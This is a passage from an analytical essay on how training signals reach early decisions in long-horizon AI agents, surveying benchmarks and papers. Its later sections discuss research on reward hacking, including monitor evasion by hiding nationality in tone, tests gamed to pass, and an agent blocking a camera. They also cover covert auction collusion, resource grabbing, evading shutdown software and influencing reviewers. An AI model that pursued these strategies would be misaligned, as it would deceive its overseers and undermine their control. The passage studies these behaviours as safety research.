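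With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the reverse curriculum alone reached 68.8% on WebShop. Adding the second stage raised this to 74.7%, and crediting early and late actions separately raised it to 80.2%. That last gain of 5.5 points is the clearest sign here of what finer credit adds when the curriculum stays the same.

The research agent's trainers could use a reverse curriculum if they had records of successful projects and could restore the agent's whole working environment at any point. They might start the agent three days before the deadline, then move the start back three days at a time. With one round of projects at each start, this would take 3 + 6 + … + 21 = 84 days, nearly half of a six-month run. The trainers would get seven rounds in that time instead of four full-length ones, but only the last would include the choices of the first three days.

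### How much of the gain comes from better credit?

The table gives the success rates each paper reports for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. It also includes Self-Guide, from *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which the agent writes a short judgement of its own progress before each action.

| Method | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, new method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, new method |
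|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6% | 91.4% | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| GraphHCA | 73.4% | 96.9% | 75.4% | 82.4% |
| GACA | 77.6% | 98.2% | 66.1% | 83.6% |
| Depth Before Breadth | 77.6% | 96.1% | 66.1% | 82.6% |
| Self-Guide | 83.6% | 95.3% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Every method beats GRPO by a wide margin, but the size of the gains is uncertain because GRPO results for the same model differ by about ten points on each benchmark, as much as some of the gains. Three of the five papers copied their GRPO figures from an earlier publication instead of running GRPO themselves.

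With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GACA reached 96.9% success, compared with 72.8% for the copied GRPO result. When the researchers switched off step-level credit in their own training setup, the agent reached 85.9%. So step-level credit accounts for 11 of the 24 points, and the rest presumably comes from differences such as longer training. The 11-point gain seems to depend on which steps get the credit, because shuffling the weights among the steps of each attempt cut success to 88.5%, below the 93.1% of the best fixed mixture. The researchers trained only one model per setting and chose the best checkpoint by its score on the evaluation tasks.

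Self-Guide outperforms GRPO even though it gives every action in an attempt the same credit. It converts the agent's judgements into small rewards, but adds these up over the attempt before computing the advantage. Even without those rewards, having the agent write its judgements during training raised ALFWorld success from 83.6% to 92.2%. Higher success than GRPO is therefore weak evidence by itself that a method has corrected the credit for early decisions.

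The controlled comparisons still all show gains of roughly 5 to 11 points: GACA against its own version without step-level credit, Self-Credit against SUPO, and the two versions of the two-stage curriculum. Plain outcome rewards evidently left some decisions undertrained, even in episodes of 15 to 50 steps.

### Did the early decisions improve?

None of these results shows that the undertrained decisions were the early ones. An agent that stopped repeating useless actions late in an episode would also succeed more often. With HCAPO, the average WebShop attempt fell from about 7.8 steps to 5.8, which could mean better planning or just fewer useless actions.

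GraphHCA offers some indirect evidence. Its gains over GRPO were largest on the two kinds of ALFWorld task that Zhu and colleagues identify as the longest. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 88% to 100% at moving one object, and from 52% to 96% at moving two. But GRPO also had the most room for improvement on the longer tasks. Another of their experiments suggests that ALFWorld needs little long-range credit. They lowered the factor of 0.95 to 0.55, which removed all differences between states eight or more steps from success. The success rate fell only from 95.7% to 90.7%, but the GRPO part of the update still covered the whole attempt.

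The *Horizon Gap* survey by Chen and colleagues covers 1,547 papers and finds that, as tasks grow longer, researchers often consider the final outcome less informative and build denser signals for both training and evaluation. The survey warns that the two kinds of signal may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If trainers reward steps that look like progress and then count such steps to measure success, the agent will appear to improve whether or not its plans are better. Evaluators should instead judge an early decision by its effect on the final result.

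A simple version of this could use the existing benchmarks. The experimenters would let one agent make the first ten moves and another finish the task, using the same model before and after training:

| | Untrained agent finishes | Trained agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent starts | 20% | 60% |
| Trained agent starts | 25% | 75% |

With these invented numbers, training the later moves adds 40 percentage points. Training the early moves adds 5 points if the untrained agent finishes and 15 if the trained agent does, because the trained agent can make use of a better start. The success rates before and after training would show only the total rise from 20% to 75%.

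To find out how early in an episode a final reward can still improve an agent's choices, experimenters would need a language-model version of the three-part task. Suppose an agent must build a piece of software and first chooses between two unfamiliar libraries. The documentation has enough information to work out which one will fail under heavy use. The experimenters invent new libraries for every task, so the agent can't have learned the answer in pre-training. The agent then takes 20, 200 or 2,000 routine actions before a single pass-or-fail test. At every length, choosing the better library raises the pass rate by 40 percentage points.

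The experiment would measure how often the agent picks the better library as training goes on. One control group would get its reward immediately after the choice, to show how quickly the model learns without a delay. Another would see a reminder of the choice before the test, to rule out forgetting as an explanation, as the passive maze did. If only the size of the effect mattered, about 25 projects would be enough to detect it, however long the middle was. If noise from the routine work interferes through shared parameters, the number of projects needed should rise with the length of the middle. Repeating the experiment with effects of 10 and 2 points would show how the effective horizon depends on the size of a decision's effect.

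## Can an agent plan further ahead than its training signal reaches?

If the proposed experiment used real libraries, the agent might already know from pre-training which was better. Pre-training is one of several ways an agent's planning horizon can exceed its effective horizon, so success on a long task doesn't by itself show that the final reward taught the agent to plan.

### Learning from records of long work

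A researcher's account of a failed project might mention that the team lost two weeks because its dataset contained duplicates. The text puts a cause and an effect that were two weeks apart within a few words of each other. A model that learns to predict such sentences therefore learns a connection that spans weeks from a training signal that spans only a few words. As a result, the research agent may check its dataset for duplicates in the first hour, even if it has never received credit for doing so in the mark on day 21. This works only for consequences that somebody has written about, in projects reasonably like the agent's own.

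Trainers can also have a model imitate complete records of long work. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) sets out the usual form. A stronger teacher model carries out N tasks, and training raises the probability that the student gives to each action a_t the teacher took after the history h_t, by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log\pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)}\mid h_t^{(i)}\big)$$

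This loss has a separate target for every action and contains no reward. Nothing that happens after the first action changes that action's target, so the effective horizon is zero. But if the teacher chose its dataset with the analysis on day 19 in mind, the student learns to choose that kind of dataset too.

Learning from a final reward gets harder as the number of decisions grows, but imitating an expert may largely avoid this problem. In the experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the gap between the student's reward and the expert's did not grow significantly with episode length, which matches the paper's theory. The theory assumes that the student's network can represent the expert's behaviour, and this may take a larger network when longer tasks require more complicated behaviour.

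Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, tried imitation on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. Their system, TerminalHorizon, builds tasks from real professional work and has a separate agent attempt each one. If the supplied files contain the hard part of the solution, the system rebuilds the task so that the agent must do that part itself. It then adds requirements that depend on earlier results. A DeepSeek model attempted each of 1,535 tasks twice, and the team kept 2,852 of the 3,070 records, which averaged 53 turns.

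Training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on these records raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, from 41.6% to 55.8%. On a test of business automation, its pass rate rose from 5.5% to 17.2%. The DeepSeek teacher had passed half of a random sample of 100 tasks. If that rate held across all the tasks, more than 40% of the records that the student imitated were failed attempts. The student evidently gained from copying how the teacher worked, whether or not the teacher succeeded.

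The effect of record length is less clear. Another team trained the same Qwen model on about 327,000 records and reached 49.4%. Those records came from a set of tasks that take the DeepSeek model only 11 turns on average. Each long record may improve the model more than a short one does, but the two sets of tasks also differ in content.

Zou and colleagues also gave the model several research problems with a budget of 12 hours each. In one, it had to combine views of a scene from different positions into a single 3D reconstruction. The original Qwen model invented its own measure of quality, scored well on it and stopped after 12 minutes. The trained model kept going, leaving out one view at a time to see what the others missed. It found gaps in the reconstruction and revised its method. Its final score on a hidden test was 27% higher. This is one illustrative case, and the difference lay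 mostly in persistence and better checking. An agent can copy both habits without working out what its first choices will lead to 12 hours later.

*AREX-2* (2026) uses similar training data, with long records of an agent repeatedly improving a solution. It examines whether this habit carries over to deep research and whether the agent makes further progress with more time. On one set of machine-learning competitions, the agent's context also included written descriptions of useful skills, so its score there reflects those descriptions as well as its training.

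### A judge who looks ahead

Trainers can teach long-range choices with short-range rewards if they have a judge who can predict consequences. Suppose an experienced reviewer reads the research agent's plan at the end of the first day and estimates its chance of passing. The reviewer gives an average score of 0.6 to plans that use dataset A and 0.4 to plans that use dataset B, and individual scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. By the earlier formula, the number of plans needed to see the difference is

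$$n\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{16\times0.1^2}{0.2^2}=4$$

With final marks, learning would take about 100 three-week projects. The effective horizon is now only one day, but the agent still learns to make a choice that pays off on day 19 because the reviewer foresees the payoff.

If the reviewer instead prefers the wrong dataset, four plans are enough to teach the agent the wrong choice, and no final mark ever corrects it. The agent also learns to write plans that look good to the reviewer, whether or not they work. Final marks eventually correct a critic that makes such mistakes, but a human reviewer improves only by checking how earlier plans turned out.

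### Short skills that extend to long tasks

An agent that has only practised short tasks might also handle long ones by treating them as a series of short ones. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is guaranteed. They studied agents whose task is to reach a given goal state g from a starting state s. Their method relies on a measure of distance d that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a waypoint w is never shorter than the shortest route:

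$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g)$$

An agent is *planning-invariant* if it takes the same action whether it is heading for a distant goal or for a waypoint on the shortest route there. Splitting the route into stages therefore doesn't change its actions.

Suppose such an agent already takes the shortest route to every goal less than c steps away. A goal up to 2c steps away has a waypoint about halfway, within that range. The agent acts as if it were heading for the waypoint, so its actions are right, and once it arrives, the goal is within range too. Its range is therefore 2c, and by the same reasoning 4c, 8c and so on. An agent that started with a range of 60 steps would need nine doublings to cover 30,720 steps, slightly more than the research agent's whole project. Myers and colleagues report that some existing methods built on such distances generalize from near goals to far ones in complex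 simulated environments.

The proof assumes that the agent has mastered short journeys from *every* state that the long one might pass through. A research agent trained on one-hour tasks has never been in the middle of a project with two weeks of disorganized notes, so it may lack even the short-range skills it needs there. The distance measure must also identify which waypoints are on the way to the goal. For a robot in a maze, geometry determines this. For the research agent, cleaned copies of dataset A and dataset B both look like progress, and knowing which one leads to a pass is most of the long-range problem. The agent needs another method for choosing the plan before it can carry it out by chaining short skills.

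### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

Chaining also requires reliability. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how reliability limits the length of task an agent can complete. As in the earlier 500-step example, an agent that gets each step right independently with probability p, and can't recover from a mistake, completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to the required success rate s gives

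$$H_s(p)=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a success rate of 50%:

| Accuracy per step | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy p from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the tasks an agent can complete half the time ten times longer. When p is close to 1, that length is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles it. The formula has the same form as the half-life of a discount factor, with accuracy in place of γ, and it has no term for how far ahead the agent plans.

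To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, because each word determines the next step. Nearly all the Qwen and Gemma models tested got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, a 32-billion-parameter model, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the 15th turn without a mistake.

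A constant error rate can't explain this, because the models were almost perfect at the start. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a model saw in its own history, the more likely it was to make another. Larger models did better on long, error-free histories, but past mistakes still made them less accurate. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. So training on short tasks can help an agent complete longer ones by stopping errors from causing more errors, without teaching the agent to look ahead.

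Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions the leading models of 2025 could do in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 9,750 steps. An agent can evidently carry out more than 2,000 steps correctly on a task that needs a planning horizon of only one step. Real projects have more kinds of error, but an agent can also undo its mistakes in them, which the formula doesn't account for.

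Real tasks show a similar pattern. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argues that METR's early results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, and the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR had estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which is fairly close given the noise.

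If long tasks required a kind of foresight that the agents lacked, their success rate should collapse beyond some length, falling faster than a constant risk predicts. Ord's curves show no obvious collapse, but he compared them with the data only informally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, whereas a constant risk per minute would make the longer tasks clearly harder.

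People's success also fell more slowly with task length than a constant risk of failure predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would give about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at recovering from mistakes. Ord points out that the same curve would appear if the group contained people of different ability.

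### An internal sense of progress

To recover from a mistake, an agent has to notice it. If the research agent can tell on day 2 that a dataset looks bad, it can replace the dataset without waiting for the mark on day 21. It may have learned to recognize bad data while training on tasks that lasted an hour. This ability to judge its own progress partly substitutes for a critic, but the agent uses it while acting, and the trainers don't have to build it separately.

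This idea is central to an argument from May 2026 about why the predicted slowdown in AI progress did not come. It treats "horizon length" as a stand-in for three separate factors:

- The *internal evaluator* is the agent's learned sense of how promising a partial result is. An external reward has to keep this sense roughly accurate, but it doesn't have to reach every decision directly.
- *Exploration* is the trying-out of ideas, which a language model does largely in its written reasoning. It helps if it improves the agent's judgement faster than its errors pile up.
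- *Plasticity* is how much later training can still change in the network after pre-training has shaped it.

Training a chess program such as AlphaZero improves its evaluation of positions but can't alter its search procedure, which is fixed code. A language model produces its own reasoning, so rewarding a successful attempt can change how it explores options as well as how it evaluates them.

The internal evaluator could plausibly allow short-range training to produce long-range behaviour. The claim that the factors scale independently is weaker, because exploration depends on the evaluator to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. A poor evaluator therefore also spoils the search, as happened when the original Qwen model stopped after 12 minutes. The argument includes no measurements of any of the three factors. If the evaluator learns from final marks, it also faces the same shortage of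 information as any other learner. The evidence given for lookahead comes from unpublished experiments in which trained models settled on a topic well before they wrote about it. These models planned ahead over a passage of text, not over weeks.

The argument also includes the experimentally testable claim that language models lag behind people in *taste*, the ability to judge whether long, uncertain projects will succeed. Most of the models' training consists of predicting other people's work, so they get little practice in choosing a direction and finding out where it leads.

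In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested one kind of taste, the choice of experiments. They recruited 24 researchers with direct experience in the relevant fields, many of them recently at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each to study the literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each of eight open-ended AI research tasks. People and models designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Everyone had the same limits on time and computation, and the researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

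Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, the best model in May would have been about 0.7 times as efficient as the best human attempt, so models may well have lagged behind humans when the argument appeared. At least for this kind of taste, such rapid improvement is hard to reconcile with the argument's claim that models struggle to exceed a ceiling set by pre-training.

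*TasteVal* doesn't settle the question for taste in the argument's full sense, because its participants were given a problem, whereas the research agent must also choose which problem to spend three weeks on. Each experiment also returns a result that can guide the next one, so a good choice needn't depend on planning far ahead.

METR's latest tests included tasks with less feedback. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models may therefore be better than experts at choosing the next experiment on a defined problem but worse at deciding what is worth doing. Neither test isolates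 foresight, however, because an evaluation can be useless for many reasons besides a failure to consider its later consequences.

### What a time horizon of one week means

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In March, the estimated length for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the 95% confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks to test the model on.

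Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 40 hours, or one working week. Under Ord's constant-risk model, it would succeed 12.5% of the time on tasks that take three working weeks, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 13 hours.

The trend is more certain than the horizon lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the estimates of human time were consistently wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of a 40-hour working week could really be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

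Everyday work also appears to be harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's published figures on real work inside the companies with METR-style horizons that others extrapolated from a general index of AI ability. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, but METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. They are self-contained, mostly technical, and have clear criteria for success.

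Even a perfectly accurate time horizon wouldn't show how far ahead a model plans, because it measures human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so its long tasks aren't just collections of short ones. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to somebody who remembers what has already been tried. This requires a good memory, but an agent could do it by dealing with each problem as it appears, planning only a few minutes ahead.

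### A season of betting

*KellyBench* (2026) tests something closer to long-range decision-making. In a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, an agent uses detailed historical data and public odds to build its own forecasting models and choose bets. Its goal is to grow its money as much as possible over the season. An episode takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

In the original test, published in April 2026, every frontier model lost money on average over five runs. The best lost 8%, and many went bankrupt in some runs. An agent that placed no bets would have lost nothing. Taylor and Taylor, whose company built the benchmark, point out that an average loss doesn't mean every run lost money, and that newer models have since joined the public leaderboard.

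Betting over a season can punish short-sighted choices. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet at even odds and wins 55% of the time. If it stakes a fraction f of its money each time, the typical growth rate per bet is

$$g(f)=0.55\ln(1+f)+0.45\ln(1-f)$$

An agent that stakes 30% of its money on each bet makes an average profit of 3% of its money per bet, compared with 1% if it stakes 10%. An agent that looked only at the next bet would therefore choose the larger stake. But after 100 bets with 55 wins, an agent staking 30% has lost 80% of its money, while one staking 10% has gained 65%. The growth rate is highest at a stake of 10%, the figure given by the *Kelly criterion*, a betting rule that the benchmark is named after.

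So an agent could lose money in *KellyBench* because it neglects long-term growth or because its forecasts are worse than the bookmakers'. In the second case, even careful stakes would lose money slowly. *KellyBench* also reports that models failed to change strategies that were doing badly, which suggests a weak sense of progress. Taylor and Taylor blame a shortage of realistic long training tasks and an industry focus on coding and other procedural tasks, which leave little room for choosing among strategies. Their explanation is reasonable, but the losses don't test it.

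### Telling foresight apart from reliability

To separate long-range planning from reliable execution, an experiment has to hold one of them fixed. Sinha and colleagues supply the plan, so their results measure only execution. They show that a model can complete thousands of steps without foresight, so the length of a completed task is poor evidence of planning. *TasteVal* holds execution fixed by giving everyone the same coding agent, so Opus 5.5's lead can't come from making fewer coding mistakes. That lead is the best evidence here that a model chooses well, though it may be looking only one or two experiments ahead each time.

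Better planning would raise an agent's METR time horizon and its TerminalHorizon score, but so would making fewer mistakes or noticing them sooner. The losses in *KellyBench* are also ambiguous, because either poor forecasts or poor long-term decisions could cause them.

A modified version of *KellyBench* could remove much of this ambiguity. The experimenters would give the agent the true probability of each result, so that it had to decide only how much to stake. They would also change the goal, because a model can recall the Kelly criterion from pre-training without looking ahead. For example, the agent might earn a reward only if its money had doubled by the last match. The best stake would then depend on how much money it had and how many matches remained. A model that adjusted its stakes correctly as the season went on would be taking the end of the season into account, rather than applying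 the Kelly criterion from memory.

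## Which long-range strategies does training reward, within the episode and beyond it?

A betting agent that plans for the end of the season is doing what its trainers want, but a research agent could also plan ahead in ways its trainers would dislike. In three weeks it has time to reserve far more computers than the project needs, work around the software that lets its operators stop it, or win the reviewer's trust with early reports and exploit that trust later. Any of these could raise the chance of a pass on day 21, though they would hardly be worth the effort on a five-minute task. However, training may be unable to teach such strategies if the final mark barely affects the updates to early actions.

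### Common strategies before rare ones

By the earlier 4/Δ² calculation, the number of projects it takes to learn a strategy depends on how much the strategy raises the pass rate, not on how late it pays off. Suppose that reserving extra computers on the first day raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points in every project. Training can pick this up in about 100 projects. If the computers help in only a share f of projects, and the agent can't tell which, the average effect shrinks to fΔ and the number becomes

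$$n\approx\frac{4}{(f\Delta)^2}$$

With f = 0.1, that is 10,000 projects. An agent that can recognize the right projects needs about 100 of them, which means about 1,000 projects in all. In the extreme case, a choice arises only once, such as whether to leave one odd result out of one report. The agent learns almost nothing about that choice from the mark, because it may never face the choice again.

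Gaining resources, avoiding interruption and winning the evaluator's favor help with almost any task, so they should be among the first long-range strategies that a noisy final reward reinforces. This ordering is inferred from the arithmetic rather than from experiments, and it assumes that the agent already tries each strategy fairly often.

Strategies whose parts work only together should take much longer to learn than single-action ones. Suppose a trick raises the pass rate by 40 points, but only if the agent takes one action in the first week and another in the third. If the agent initially takes each action in 5% of projects, independently, taking the first action raises the pass rate by only 2 points on average. Learning to take it requires 1/0.05² = 400 times as many projects as learning a one-action trick with the same payoff. Fewer projects are needed if the agent begins taking the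 second action more often for some other reason.

Training can favour a strategy with a small effect despite noise in the reward. If the agent tries a strategy in half of its projects, the strategy's effect Δ after n projects is Δ√n standard errors. For an effect of 2 percentage points (Δ = 0.02), this is 0.63 after 1,000 projects, so the accumulated updates would favour the strategy about 74% of the time, rising to 98% after 10,000 projects. If a company relies on noise for safety, training for longer weakens that protection.

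The argument about rare choices has a bigger gap, which is that the agent might learn a general habit of working out what a particular reviewer wants to see and then providing it. The habit is useful in every project, even though the details differ, so training could reinforce it quickly. The agent could then work out the details with planning ability it got from pre-training. One-off choices go unreinforced only if the network learns each of them separately, and large pre-trained networks are used because they generalize across cases.

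### Taking away the reward for planning ahead

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the high reward requires at least two steps. The method is meant to work even when no human can recognize the hack.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, deliberately cuts the training signal to one step. Ordinary training favours actions for the reward they bring now plus all the reward they lead to later. MONA chooses

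$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left[r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right]$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. For the research agent, a step might be one day, with a score each evening from a reviewer like the earlier one who judged first-day plans. The agent could still gain by fooling today's reviewer, but it would gain nothing today by preparing a deception for next week.

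The Google DeepMind team compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings and gave both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For example, if the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, the agent can test only isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "true" will pass. This agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on a hidden set of good tests. The pattern was clear across ten runs of each method, but the setup was slightly artificial because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something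 to improve.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the invented data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1, yet the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model performed the same after this change, and scored about as well as an honest model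 could.

Both of these episodes have only two steps, so they show that ordinary training can link a set-up to the reward that follows, but not that it can do so over weeks. The third setting has longer episodes but is much simpler. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can use a block to obstruct the camera, which lets it push in two blocks and score twice. It loses 0.01 points per step, so pushing in the second block raises its total score if doing so takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

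With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one block and stopped. With a longer horizon, it obstructed the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Even with a lot of noise, though, they could find a horizon at which it did the job without obstructing the camera. They computed these policies from a complete description of the grid, so the result shows which behaviour each horizon favours, but not how many attempts an agent would need to learn it from a noisy reward.

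### Evidence on the order of learning

A further test on the loan task gives some support to the inference about which strategies come first. The test measured how much the ordinarily trained model's trick depended on coordination between its two steps. Early in training, the model found a trick that needed little coordination and was effectively a single-step hack. Later it found a better one that did need coordination. We would expect this order from the 400-fold penalty for joint actions, although a single task with two steps can't establish a general rule.

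Farquhar and colleagues also describe an experiment that they left out of the main results because it was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each was sure to have the higher spending limit in half of them, so both would have done best by taking turns to win at a tiny price. During training they tried to arrange this by telling each other their limits, dropping hints, and encoding a limit in the opening bid, where 0.0001 meant a high limit and 0.01 a low one. Their rewards rose sharply when this worked, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits.

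So training can fail to make a strategy persist even when the strategy is profitable and the agent can discover it. The researchers attribute this to the learning set-up, in which two agents were changing at once and the episodes were much longer than in the other tests. Better training methods might well have produced the collusion, so this result is not evidence that long episodes are safe.

### A short update can still carry a distant reward

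A short horizon was not protective in one variation on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model, rather than an overseer, read each summary and made the loan decision, and the result served as the approval score. Each update still covered only one step, but the agent soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone again, because summaries that did so led the frozen model to better decisions.

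A critic that learns from final marks has the same weakness, even at λ = 0. It gives immediate credit for whatever tended to precede a pass in past projects, such as the confident progress notes in the earlier example, so the final reward still affects which first-week actions are reinforced. A small λ, or daily updates based on predictions, therefore gives none of MONA's protection, which comes from using overseer approval that doesn't depend on outcomes.

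Discounting is a weaker safeguard against long reward hacks than MONA's hard limit of M steps. Discounting only shrinks a distant reward, while the limit gives rewards more than M steps away no direct influence. An agent might still learn a long hack under the hard limit if the first step happens to earn reward within M steps and leaves the agent close enough to learn the rest.

### What MONA costs

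If an agent gets credit only for plans its overseer can recognize as good, it won't learn plans that are good in ways the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that experts at first thought was a blunder. An agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. For the research agent, the equivalent is an experiment on day 2 that looks odd but makes the project succeed on day 19.

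The method can do more than copy people, however. If the overseer's approval of each action equals the result an expert would go on to achieve after it, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. With perfect approval, the agent finds the best policy. In practice, the agent's foresight is only as good as the overseer's. The researchers don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think monitoring and fixing hacks as they appear is still good enough.

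The length of a step also matters, because MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming test, the agent could still have written a program that stored the expected answers. If the research agent's step is a day, the agent can fabricate an experiment in an afternoon and get approval that evening. Shorter steps prevent more of these hacks but require more approvals, and for a very capable agent the safe length might be too short to be practical.

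Removing the reward for a strategy also does not remove the ability to use it. Citing Richard Ngo's 2020 critique of short-sighted training, Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" from other parts of its training might pursue multi-step hacks that reinforcement learning never encouraged. An agent that gets its ability to plan from pre-training might also get goals from it.

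### Influence over people

The reviewer is part of the research agent's environment, and three weeks of contact could change what the reviewer values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses tasks in which a system's actions can change the preferences that determine its reward. Earlier authors had disagreed about whether shorter or longer horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon affects the incentive to influence people in three separate ways.

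Some kinds of influence take time. If it takes ten steps to change someone's mind, a system trained on five-step episodes can't do it in training.

Second, influence may have an initial cost that only a long horizon repays. In their example, a recommender system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first conspiracy video, which earns −100, but once it has changed his views he rates each later one at +100. If showing Bob nothing earns zero, influencing him over H steps earns

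$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2)$$

This is worthwhile only when H is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of tasks in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the person's preferences than it ever could before, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change them.

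Third, a system with a longer planning horizon can account for the delayed downsides of influencing users. For example, clickbait earns a click now but makes users trust the site less afterwards. A system that plans one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further ahead will avoid it. Planning depth is separate from the length of the interaction. A system may serve the same user for years, but if it makes a new one-step plan at each visit, it will ignore how each choice affects later visits.

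A single final reward changes the second effect. Bob's changed preferences produce reward again at every step, but the research agent is rewarded only once. A longer project therefore gives the agent more time to win over its reviewer, but doesn't multiply the benefit of doing so. The third effect makes a short horizon look less safe. Overselling a weak result in week one might please the reviewer but lead to an embarrassing correction in week three. The agent can learn not to oversell only if training assigns credit for the week-three outcome to the week-one choice.

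### Helping the next episode

An agent's work in one project could affect the next, as in the earlier example of a shared code library that nobody resets between projects. The effective horizon would seem to end with the mark, even if it covered all three weeks, but whether training rewards work that benefits later projects depends on the learning algorithm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with a very small game.

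The game is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. In each round it can cooperate or defect, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +½ | 0 |

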